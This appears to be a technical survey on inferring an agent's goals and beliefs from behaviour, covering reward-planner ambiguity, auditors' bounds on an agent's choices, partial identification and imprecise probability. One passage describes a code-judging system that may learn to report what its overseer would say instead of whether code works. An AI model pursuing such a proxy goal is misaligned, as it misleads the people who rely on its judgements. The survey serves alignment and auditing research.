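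Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation of a human policy is much longer than the shortest one. They don't prove this but give several reasons. A reasonable account of a person has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so any one account contains judgements that the policy doesn't determine. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for getting from behaviour to preferences, despite a very long search.

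The proved part of the argument is weaker than it sounds, because it treats differences of up to c bits as negligible. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a 20-bit difference makes one explanation about a million times more probable than another. More data would not change those odds, because the explanations are observationally equivalent. In a language where reversing the signs takes 20 bits, the prior would therefore strongly favour either the intended explanation or its mirror image, whichever is shorter. But in most languages, replacing a maximum with a minimum takes almost no extra bits, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for a reasonable language.

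The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for some machines. The shortest program that produces a chess engine's moves may well be its search procedure applied to its scoring of positions, which is already a planner with a goal. If so, the intended explanation is about as short as any other, and the pairs in the table only add instructions to it.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent pair stays near the minimum, and so do the other two if planners can read a reward function's code. Minimising only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, while minimising only the planner's favours the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three, but an explanation could still meet that requirement by using one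 of the pairs in some states and another in the rest.

### What could single out the intended explanation

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation cannot supply these assumptions. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

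With a few mild assumptions, we can infer a lot about the robot's goal from its behavior. Suppose the robot's reward depends only on its location, and the robot earns more of that reward than an agent that acts at random. In model M, a robot that always seeks must then get more reward at the dock than in the hall. But the second assumption is false if the robot wants to be in the hall and wrongly believes that seeking leads there. It would then do worse than random, and we would infer the opposite of its goal.

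Another reply is to use knowledge of the agent's structure. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker with a full house that only four tens would beat. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. The two explanations pair opposite goals with opposite beliefs, yet lead to the same call. An observer who could read Alice's algorithm could tell them apart, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer knows what the variables in the algorithm stand for, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

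Simplicity is also more useful when an explanation must cover several policies. Suppose a thousand robots have the same planning software but different goals. One planner and a thousand short reward functions would probably take less space to describe than a thousand separate policies, which counts against the indifferent explanation. Simplicity still doesn't rule out the anti-rational mirror image, because reversing the shared planner and all the reward functions adds very little to the description. It may therefore reveal the form of the goals but not their sign.

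### Poor models, poor planning and habit

Related ambiguities remain even when the observer knows much more. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the goal, the agent's world model and its planning procedure are all known, and ask how much of a disappointing result is due to the model and how much to the planning. They attribute to planning the loss that would remain if the agent had a correct world model, and attribute the rest to the model.

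For example, a delivery agent with three routes might always take route A, which is worth 0. Its world model wrongly ranks route B below A, and its planner leaves out route C, which is worth 10. With a correct model and the same planner, the agent would take B. The agent falls 10 short of the best route. If B is worth 7, the faulty model accounts for 7 of that shortfall and the planner for 3. If B is worth 2, the split is 2 and 8. The delivery records are the same in both cases because the agent never tries B.

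Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a total loss of c, no method based on such records can guarantee an average error below c/2 in dividing the loss. Always splitting it evenly already guarantees an error no greater than c/2. The records lack information about actions the agent hasn't taken, which an intervention can supply. Here, sending the agent down route B would be enough.

Habit can also look like preference. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, study language models that act through a "harness", the prompts, tools and control logic around the model. Their theory covers training that rewards success but penalises departures from a reference policy. The best policy is then

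π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/τ),

where π_ref is the reference policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If there are two actions and τ = 1, each of these combinations produces a policy that chooses the first action 80% of the time:

| Reference probability of the first action | Its advantage in long-term value over the other |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.77 |

Behaviour determines only the differences between the combined scores, Q + τ log π_ref. Mu and colleagues show that different reference policies, rewards and even transition laws can produce the same differences. They represent each class of equivalent models by the scores that average zero in each state, here 0.69 and −0.69. An analyst who has the reference policy (for example, the model before training) can subtract its contribution and recover the differences in Q. These differences still don't separate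 the rewards from the agent's expectations about what will follow.

The scores also depend on how the harness presents the task. When Mu and colleagues reversed the order of the fields in a trained model's input, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, even though the best decisions were unchanged. An auditor who saw only the reversed version could easily mistake this sensitivity to format for a different goal or a lack of planning ability.

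People's judgements of AI outputs raise the same problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds that a rater chooses output i over output j as β(vᵢ − vⱼ) + η, where v is the rater's considered value for each output, β is attention and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. If a rater chooses i 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. With full attention (β = 1), this could reflect a value difference of 1 and no default, or a value difference of −1 and a default of 2. It could also reflect no attention and a default of 1. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind cannot separate these explanations, and a prior alone doesn't solve the problem either.

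### Do interpretivists face the same ambiguity?

Interpretivists in the philosophy of mind hold that the best overall interpretation of an agent fixes what it believes and wants. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a well-known version, predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Levine considers this stance increasingly useful for AI agents, since when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator will ask what it was trying to do. But Levine accepts that only further assumptions can remove the ambiguity between goals and world models.

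Many interpretivists would reply that some of these assumptions are part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. Under Donald Davidson's principle of charity, interpreters should attribute mostly true beliefs to an agent and make sense of its actions in light of them. This gives them a reason to reject the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. The principle is less helpful for choosing between the two robots that store charge, because both act sensibly. Interpreters might favour the robot whose probability of a power cut is closer to the true frequency, but that is the rational expectations assumption again, and it misdescribes an agent whose unusual preferences hide a false belief.

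Interpretivists can also accept the ambiguity. Dennett allowed that two different interpretations might do equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. On this view, the only facts about the agent are those that all the best interpretations share.

That position is consistent, but it concerns everything the agent would do, including how it would respond to new information. An auditor has only a limited record of what the agent has done. If a robot hoards charge because it overestimates the risk of a power cut, accurate figures should change its behaviour, provided it trusts them. They may make little difference if it hoards charge because of what it wants. An interpretivist can agree that there is a fact about how the robot would respond, but the auditor can't learn it from a record in which nobody has given the robot the figures.

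## What can be predicted about an agent without choosing one world model?

If some alternative to an action is better in every world model that fits an agent's record, an auditor can safely predict that the agent will avoid that action. The auditor doesn't have to choose a world model to do this, but in a new environment may be able to make few such predictions, or none. Bellot and colleagues work out when such predictions are possible. For most of their results they assume that the agent's goal is known, so that only its beliefs are in doubt.

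### Grounding and the preference gap

The agent's world model is a structural causal model, and the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under it. Utility, written Y, is a measured quantity between 0 and 1, such as a training reward. The auditor has unlimited data on what follows each decision in the training environment.

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the true probabilities of what follows each decision there:

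P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d,

where V stands for all the observed variables, P for the true probabilities and P̂ for the agent's. This is a reasonable assumption about an agent that learned by trial and error in that environment. But by the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, two agents can agree on all these probabilities and still disagree about what would happen if someone intervened on another variable.

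The *preference gap* between decisions d and d* is the difference in their expected utility in the new environment, according to the agent's world model:

Δ(d over d*) = Ê[Y | d] − Ê[Y | d*].

The auditor doesn't know which world model the agent has, so can only calculate the range of gaps across all the compatible ones. If even the smallest gap is positive, the agent will not choose d*. Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the auditor can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the auditor can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for a safety guarantee when the dangerous decisions are among those ruled out.

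### The medical example

Suppose an AI system chooses between treatments A and B for a disease. Recovery has a utility of 1 and any other outcome 0. In the training environment, 40% of patients have high blood pressure, and the system has the exact recovery rates on each treatment for patients with high and low blood pressure. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which keeps everyone's blood pressure high.

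Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that the system might have. Both contain five equally common types of patient, which nobody can observe directly:

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training on | With high blood pressure, model 1 | With high blood pressure, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Low | B only | Neither | A only |
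| 3 | Low | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | High | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Low | Neither | B only | A only |

The models agree on everything in the training data, where 40% of patients recover on A and 60% on B. They also agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is high with or without the second drug. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has seen with high blood pressure. When the second drug makes every patient's blood pressure high, the expected utilities of A and B are 0.2 and 0.8 in model 1, but 0.8 and 0.4 in model 2.

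An auditor who selected model 1 would confidently predict treatment B, with a preference gap of 0.6. An auditor who selected model 2 would predict A, with a gap of 0.4. More training data would not correct either of them. An auditor also cannot safely assume that the system will keep its old preference for B, because it would switch to A under model 2. If model 1 correctly describes the patients but the system believes model 2, it will give them A, and 20% will recover instead of 80%.

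### Deriving the bounds

Fixing blood pressure at high changes nothing for patients who already had high blood pressure, so their outcomes are known. The outcomes of all the others could be anything. If z is the fixed value, the expected utility of treatment d therefore satisfies

P_d(z, Y=1) ≤ Ê[Y | d, z fixed] ≤ P_d(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d(z).

In training, 20% of patients on treatment A had high blood pressure and recovered. The 60% with low blood pressure might all fail or all recover once the second drug raises it, so the expected utility of A is between 0.2 and 0.8. For B, the known part is 40%, and the range is 0.4 to 1. The smallest possible gaps are

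B over A: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

A over B: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

Both numbers are negative, so the auditor cannot rule out either treatment. Without any data both would be −1, so the data carry some information. No further analysis of the same data could improve the bound of −0.4, because model 2 has exactly that gap.

B's advantage over A can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, but the larger positive range is not by itself evidence for B. If we keep the five types and fill in the unseen outcomes in every possible way, we get 64 world models. B is better in 42 of them, A is better in 7, and they tie in 15. As with the earlier counts of causal graphs, we can read these counts as probabilities only if every model is equally likely.

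### When an auditor can rule out a decision

The main theorem covers any intervention that fixes some variables at values z, and allows the agent to see a context c, such as a patient's test results, before it decides. Let L(d) be the lowest expected utility that decision d has in any compatible world model, and H(d*) the highest that d* has. For each decision d, let m(d) be the average utility in training cases with context c and values z, p(d) the share of such cases, and q(d) the share of cases in which the fixed variables had other values. Bellot and colleagues prove that

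L(d) = m(d) p(d) / ( p(d) + q(d) )

H(d*) = ( m(d*) p(d*) + q(d*) ) / ( p(d*) + q(d*) ),

and that a grounded agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if L(d) > H(d*) for some pair of decisions. The auditor can estimate m, p and q for every decision from the training data. The denominators allow for the possibility that the intervention changes which cases fall into the context.

If the decision affects neither the context nor the fixed variables, the condition simplifies to

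( m(d) − m(d*) ) × p > q.

In the training cases that resembled the new situation, d must have done better than d*. This advantage, multiplied by the share of such cases, must be larger than the share of cases in which the fixed variables had other values.

Among patients with high blood pressure, 100% recovered on B and 50% on A. With no further context, the left side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the condition fails. With the same recovery rates, the auditor could rule out A if more than two thirds of the training patients had high blood pressure. If half or fewer did, no difference in recovery rates would be large enough to rule it out.

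### What changes the bounds

Bellot and colleagues recalculate the smallest possible gaps in the medical example under several other assumptions:

| What the auditor assumes | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded system, blood pressure fixed at high | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Blood pressure will change in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |
| 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
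| Approximately grounded system, blood pressure fixed at high | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Internal goal only correlated with recovery, blood pressure fixed at high | −0.64 | −0.82 |

If the system knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, no training data can limit its preferences. Some knowledge of the new environment helps. For example, if the hospital serves older patients and tells the system that 90% of them have high blood pressure, the bounds in the third row apply to the system's choices for those patients. Bellot and colleagues note that the formula behind this row may not give the tightest possible bounds.

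*Approximate grounding* allows the system's probabilities to be slightly wrong, in the example by up to 0.1 for any event. Bellot and colleagues estimated the bounds by sampling probability distributions close to the true one and recording the lowest gaps, but sampling can miss the extremes. Moving 0.1 of the probability by hand in the least favourable direction gives bounds of −0.6 and −0.9. A system that detects only differences in utility above some threshold is also harder to predict, because the smallest gap must then exceed that threshold rather than zero.

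The last row drops the assumption that the system pursues the measured goal. Suppose it has its own standard of health, and at least 90% of the patients who recover count as healthy by this standard, whatever their treatment and blood pressure. The known part of B's expected utility falls from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Nothing limits how many patients who don't recover count as healthy by the system's standard, so A's expected utility could be as high as 1, and the smallest gap is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. With no known relationship between the two goals, both bounds return to −1.

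In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which shares two authors with Bellot and colleagues' paper, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe this result as limited to internal goals that stay correlated with the measured one when the environment changes. They study what can happen when the goals don't stay correlated. Suppose a system learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of them correct. It may learn to report whether the code works or to report what the engineer would say. Both goals produce the same answers in training but different answers on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well in training may produce an agent with either goal. The two papers are consistent on this point, because if code of this kind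 never appeared in training, P(z) is zero, and Bellot and colleagues' bounds are −1 as well.

Two kinds of evidence tighten the bounds, although the paper gives no numbers for them. One is grounding in several environments, each of which already fixes some of the variables that the new environment will fix. The auditor can calculate a bound from each and keep the tightest. Suppose the new hospital controls both diet and blood pressure, and the system also trained on a trial with the same diet, in which 80% of patients had high blood pressure. Only 20% of the cases differ from the new situation, so the auditor can rule out a treatment if its recovery rate among the patients with high blood pressure was more than 0.25 below the other treatment's.

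The other is knowledge of the causal structure. The bounds are wide because a hidden factor might affect both blood pressure and recovery. They tighten if some recorded variable accounts for all such factors and the system's world model reflects this. If there is no hidden common cause at all, fixing blood pressure at high has the same effect as observing that it is high. The expected utilities are then 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and the system is strongly predictable.

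### Perceived harm and unfairness

An auditor may also want to know whether a system's decisions are harmful or unfair according to its own world model. Bellot and colleagues define the harm of a decision d, relative to a default d₀, as the probability that a patient would recover under d₀ but not under d. The data show how many patients recover on each treatment, but not whether they are the same patients. This limits the perceived harm to a range:

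max{ 0, E_d₀[Y] − E_d[Y] } ≤ harm ≤ min{ E_d₀[Y], 1 − E_d[Y] }.

(The paper prints E_d[Y] where its definition of harm requires 1 − E_d[Y].) In the training environment, the harm of giving B instead of A is between 0 and 0.4, and the harm of giving A instead of B is between 0.2 and 0.6. The auditor can therefore conclude that, in the system's world model, giving everyone A instead of B would deprive at least a fifth of patients of a recovery.

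Behaviour reveals much less about perceived unfairness. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a group if the group's members would have had the same expected utility as members of another group. Suppose that 70% of a group's members have a good outcome. Nobody has observed these people as members of the other group, so their success rate there could be anything from 0 to 1, and that rate minus their actual rate could be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour can never show that a system's world model implies unfair treatment, or that it implies nearly fair treatment.

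Bellot and colleagues also consider a definition based on direct discrimination, which compares outcomes when group membership changes and everything else stays fixed. The data narrow the range of this difference, but the range their formula gives always includes zero, so it cannot establish unfairness either.

### Manski's partial identification

The method behind these bounds comes from econometrics. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a quantity is partially identified if the observed data are compatible with more than one of its values. Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind for treatment effects in 1990. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains the derivation, which fills in each unobserved outcome with its logical extremes, 0 and 1.

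Suppose 60% of patients chose a drug and 70% of them recovered, while half of the others recovered. If everyone had taken the drug, the recovery rate would have been between 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, if none of the others had recovered, and 0.82, if all of them had. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 0.2 and 0.8. The average effect of the drug is therefore between −0.38 and 0.62. Without assumptions, such a range always includes zero and has a width of 1, which is half the width it would have without data. Bellot and colleagues can sometimes exclude zero because their auditor knows how each decision works for the whole training population.

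Further assumptions narrow the bounds. A common one is monotonicity, for example that a treatment never harms anyone. In the medical example, an auditor might assume that, in the system's world model, raising a patient's blood pressure never prevents a recovery. At least 60% of patients would then recover on B, as in training, and B's smallest possible advantage over A would rise from −0.4 to −0.2. The auditor still couldn't rule out A, but readers could see how much this assumption narrows the bounds, as Molinari recommends.

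In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) objects to choosing one hypothesis among those that fit the data. Milton Friedman advised scientists to choose by simplicity and fruitfulness, while admitting that the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski replies that Friedman never explained why they should choose at all, when they could report the predictions of every plausible hypothesis. He knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and says exact predictions based on unsupported assumptions show "incredible certitude".

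*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) accepts simplicity as a criterion for comparing algorithms, but not as evidence about the world. It also repeats Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", according to which stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

Dominitz and Manski divide decisions under uncertainty into two steps. A decision maker should first discard every dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative is at least as good in all possible states of the world and better in at least one. The second step is to choose among the remaining actions, and there is no uniquely best way to do this. Bellot and colleagues' auditor rules out the agent's decisions in much the same way, with the compatible world models as the possible states. The auditor can then stop and prepare for each remaining decision. But a hospital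 deciding whether to use the medical system must still choose, so it needs a criterion such as the worst-case rule described earlier for planning with unknown rewards.

### The cost of wide bounds

The main drawback of this approach is that the bounds are often too wide to act on, especially when many variables change at once. Suppose a new environment fixes seven independent variables, each of which already had its new value in 90% of training cases. All seven had their new values together in only 48% of cases, so an auditor using the training data alone cannot rule out any decision, however much the outcomes differed. Bellot and colleagues also assume unlimited data and a system without feedback loops, so a real audit would be even more uncertain.

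Reporting only the bounds can also hide what the data show. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach "principled and coherent", but points out that two data sets can give the same bounds even though only one of them shows a clear effect in some part of the population. It recommends reporting both the bounds and that effect. In the medical example, the second drug makes no difference to patients whose blood pressure was already high, and the system knows that they do better on B. If the system can see each patient's earlier blood pressure, the auditor can firmly predict that it will give these patients B.

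Real systems may also be more regular than the worst case allows. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, with the stakes described as a threshold, as how bad each error would be or as a bet. They inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to some of the questions about a case, then used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions, even when the method had not been fitted to that subject area, that way of describing the stakes or either one. Predictions for weaker models were much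 less accurate.

Bellot and colleagues do not use a system's statements about its own future choices, because it may not do what it says. Smolin and Wilder's results give some reason to ask the system anyway. For the best models, one stated probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as the belief inferred from all the other answers. However, every decision in the study was a single choice that depended on one yes-or-no question, and they always inferred the belief about a case from other answers about the same case. Their results therefore don't show how well an auditor could predict the medical system's choices after the second drug has changed the patients' blood pressure.

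## Why does imprecise probability choose the largest equivalent set?

The previous section used sets of world models to describe an auditor's uncertainty about an agent. An agent can also represent its own uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If it judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set, many sets lead to the same choices. Theorists represent these equivalent sets by the largest one, which contains all the others. The largest set is easy to define, and using it loses nothing that such an agent's choices could reveal. But under a different decision rule, enlarging the set can change the agent's choices.

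### Credal sets and lower expectations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) introduces the subject with a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability distribution makes both choices maximize expected value, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires it to be less probable.

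A credal set can explain them. Let the set C contain every distribution in which red has probability 1/3, blue has anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest. The lower expectation of a bet f is

E_C(f) = the lowest value of E_P[f] for any distribution P in C.

For bets that pay 1, the lower expectation is 1/3 on red, 0 on blue, 2/3 on "not red" and 1/3 on "not blue". An agent that follows the maximin rule, which picks the option with the highest lower expectation, makes both common choices.

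No single distribution in this set explains both choices, so the set has to describe the person's own uncertainty, not just our uncertainty about which distribution the person has in mind.

As with the cautious gambler's coin, filling in the mixtures of a set's members changes no lower expectation. This is because a mixture of P and Q with weights w and 1 − w satisfies

E[f] = w E_P[f] + (1 − w) E_Q[f],

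which is at least the smaller of E_P[f] and E_Q[f]. If an agent considers two probabilities for an event, 0.2 and 0.6, we can therefore add every probability in between.

Adding limit points also leaves every lower expectation unchanged. Suppose a set contains probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.2 but not 0.2 itself. Its expected values then come arbitrarily close to the value at 0.2. The lower expectation is the greatest lower bound of the expected values, so adding 0.2 doesn't change it. But adding 0.19 would reduce the lower expectation of a bet on the event, and adding 0.61 would do the same for a bet against it. The largest equivalent set is therefore the interval from 0.2 to 0.6.

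### One closed, convex set for each list of values

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and closed if it contains its limit points. Peter Walley's theory of 1991 shows that closed, convex sets of distributions match lists of lower expectations one to one. According to Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Walley starts from the highest price that a person would pay for each gamble. These prices are coherent if the person's willingness to buy some gambles never implies that they should pay more for another. When every gamble has a price, coherence comes down to three conditions:

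- The price of a gamble is at least its lowest possible payoff.
- Multiplying a gamble's payoffs by a positive number multiplies its price by the same number.
- The price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices.

Any coherent list of prices gives the lower expectations of exactly one closed, convex set of distributions. That set contains every distribution under which each gamble's expected value is at least its price. Miranda adds that convexity "is not really an issue here", because adding all mixtures of a set's distributions doesn't change the willingness to buy and sell that the set expresses.

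The match requires a price for every gamble. If only a few gambles have prices, a larger set of distributions may fit. In Miranda's example, a game-show contestant will draw a ball from an urn. He would pay up to €5,000 for a gamble that pays €10,000 if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and nothing if it is black. He would pay up to €4,000 for one that pays nothing if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and €9,000 if it is black. If the urn holds ten balls, 12 compositions fit these prices, and adding all their mixtures changes no lower expectation. The set of all distributions that fit the two prices is larger, although Miranda equates it with the set of compositions and their mixtures. It includes a 5/9 chance of green and a 4/9 chance of black, while none of the 12 compositions has more than half green balls. A bet that pays €1 unless the ball is green has a lower expectation of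 €0.50 under the 12 compositions and about €0.44 under the larger set. An observer who can ask about any gamble can therefore distinguish the two sets, which are equivalent for an observer who knows only the two prices.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, reach a similar result from preferences between acts, where an act assigns a prize, or a lottery over prizes, to each state of the world. Three of their axioms are familiar: the agent can rank all acts consistently, its preferences are continuous, and it never prefers an act that is worse in every state. The other two are more distinctive:

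- **Certainty-independence.** Mixing two acts with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy these five axioms if and only if the agent follows the maximin rule for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions. As in Savage's convention, a prize has the same utility in every state. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, in which case a constant utility function fits the preferences with any set.

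To prove uniqueness, suppose that two different closed, convex sets represent the same preferences. Some distribution then belongs to only one of them. A hyperplane separates it from the other set, which gives an act with a lower expected utility under this distribution than under any in the other set. The agent would then have to be indifferent between the act and each of two different sure payments, which is a contradiction. For example, a bet that pays 1 if an event doesn't happen is worth a sure 0.4 if the event's probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, but a sure 0.5 if it ranges from 0.2 to 0.5.

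### How infra-Bayesianism completes a set

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that have to learn about environments too complex to model exactly. A hypothesis may describe one regularity, such as "every second bit is 0", and leave everything else open. Kosoy and Appel wanted any two different hypotheses to behave differently, so they looked for a canonical form for each class of equivalent hypotheses.

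In their theory, a hypothesis is a set B of pairs (m, b). The measure m gives a weight to each outcome, as a probability distribution does, but the weights need not sum to 1. The constant b is an amount of value that doesn't depend on the outcome. A query is a continuous function f that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis answers it with

E_B(f) = the lowest value of m(f) + b for any pair in B,

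where m(f) is the sum of the values of f, each multiplied by its weight. (If B has no lowest value, the answer is again the greatest lower bound.) A credal set is the special case in which the weights of every pair sum to 1 and every constant is 0.

Two hypotheses are equivalent if they answer every query in the same way. The completion of B first adds limit points and mixtures, as before. It then adds the sum of any pair in the set and any pair (m*, b*) for which m*(f) + b* is nonnegative for every query f. This sum gives every query at least as high a value as the original pair did, so adding it never changes the minimum. m* may have negative weights if b* is at least as large as their total size, because f never exceeds 1.

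For the event with probability 0.2 or 0.6, a query is a pair of values, x if the event happens and y if it doesn't. These are some members of the completed set, with the weight on the event first, then the weight on its absence, then the constant:

| Pair | Origin | Value it gives the query |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8; 0) | Original | 0.2x + 0.8y |
| (0.6, 0.4; 0) | Original | 0.6x + 0.4y |
| (0.4, 0.6; 0) | Mixture of the originals | 0.4x + 0.6y |
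| (0.6, 0.4; 0.3) | Second original plus (0, 0; 0.3) | 0.6x + 0.4y + 0.3 |
| (0.5, 0.4; 0.1) | Second original plus (−0.1, 0; 0.1) | 0.5x + 0.4y + 0.1 |

The last pair replaces some of the weight on the event with a guaranteed 0.1. This can't lower any value if x is at most 1. If queries could have values as high as 10, the pair would assign a guaranteed 10 a value of only 9.1, and adding it would change the hypothesis's values. The largest set therefore depends on which queries we allow.

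Kosoy and Appel prove that the completed set cannot be enlarged, because it already contains every pair that never gives a query a lower value than the hypothesis's own answer. They also prove that two different non-empty completed sets give different answers to at least one query. As in the proof for credal sets, a hyperplane separates one set from a pair that it lacks. The last step of the completion ensures that this hyperplane corresponds to a permitted query.

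The completed set is unbounded, since we can always increase the constants, but its minimal points give a much smaller description of it. A minimal point is a pair that we cannot make by adding a nonzero pair (m*, b*) of the permitted kind to another member of the set. In the example, the minimal points are the pairs (p, 1 − p; 0) with p from 0.2 to 0.6, which are the original credal set and its mixtures. The minimal points determine the answer to every query, and applying the last step to them rebuilds the whole set. Two closed, convex sets are therefore equivalent exactly when they have the same minimal points.

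A completed set is called an infradistribution if its minimal points have no negative weights, its answers vary continuously with the query, and its answers to the constant queries 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. Each infradistribution corresponds to a unique function from queries to answers. This function is concave, meaning the answer to a mixture of two queries is at least the same mixture of their answers, and it never decreases when a query's values increase. The largest set is therefore another way to write down the hypothesis's answers. It is also the only maximal set in its class, whereas several maximal ancestral graphs can be equivalent.

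### Why updating needs values for outcomes that did not happen

Suppose one distribution in a credal set gave an observation a probability of 0.5, and another gave it 0.01. If the agent updates each by Bayes' rule, rescaling both to a total of 1, it loses the information that the first gave the observation 50 times the probability. If it leaves the totals at 0.5 and 0.01, the second will tend to look like the worst case only because it has so little weight left. The constant b solves this problem by recording the value the agent expected from the outcomes it can now rule out.

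In an example from Kosoy and Appel, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the result correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is clearly sensible. The agent's plan for heads then has these expected values before the toss:

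| Plan for heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should plan to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what it can still earn, each answer is worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it has no reason to keep to its plan. If it weights the heads branch by one half and adds the expected value of the tails branch (0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second), it gets the numbers in the table again.

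The general rule keeps the part of m that fits the observation and adds the value of the excluded outcomes to b. It then shifts and rescales the whole set so that the constant queries 0 and 1 get the answers 0 and 1 again. Rescaling each pair separately would give wrong results, because the completed set in the earlier example includes (0.6, 5.4; 0), which would become a probability of 0.1, well outside the original interval.

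The excluded outcomes don't affect the choice of an agent with a single distribution, because they add the same amount to every option, but they can determine which environment is the worst case for a maximin agent. The maximin agent's updated hypothesis then depends on what it values and what it had planned to do in other circumstances, so an observer who recovered that hypothesis would not have isolated the agent's beliefs.

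### Equivalent for which decision rule?

Maximin is only one way to choose with a set of probabilities. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six criteria, and they don't all treat the same sets as equivalent. Suppose that an agent can bet 1 on the event, bet 1 against it or take a sure 0.55:

| Option | Value if p = 0.2 | Value if p = 0.6 | Lower expectation | Best when p is |
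|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the event | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 or more |
| Bet against it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 or less |
| Sure 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

A maximin agent takes the sure payment whether its set contains only 0.2 and 0.6 or the whole interval between them. Adding the mixtures does change what the agent may choose under Isaac Levi's rule of E-admissibility, which allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. The rule allows only the two bets when the set contains just 0.2 and 0.6, but it also allows the sure payment when the set contains the whole interval.

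A third rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some single alternative is better under every member of the set. It allows all three options with either set. If one option beats another under both 0.2 and 0.6, it also does so under every probability in between, so comparing options in pairs gives the same results with or without the mixtures.

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues find that, of these rules, maximin distinguishes the fewest convex sets of probabilities and E-admissibility the most. For example, suppose the set contains every probability for an event above 0.4 and up to 0.75. A bet that pays 1 if the event occurs is then better than a sure 0.4 under every member of the set. Maximality therefore rejects the sure payment, but maximin is indifferent because both options have a lower expectation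 of 0.4. Adding 0.4 to the set changes nothing for maximin, but maximality would then allow the sure payment.

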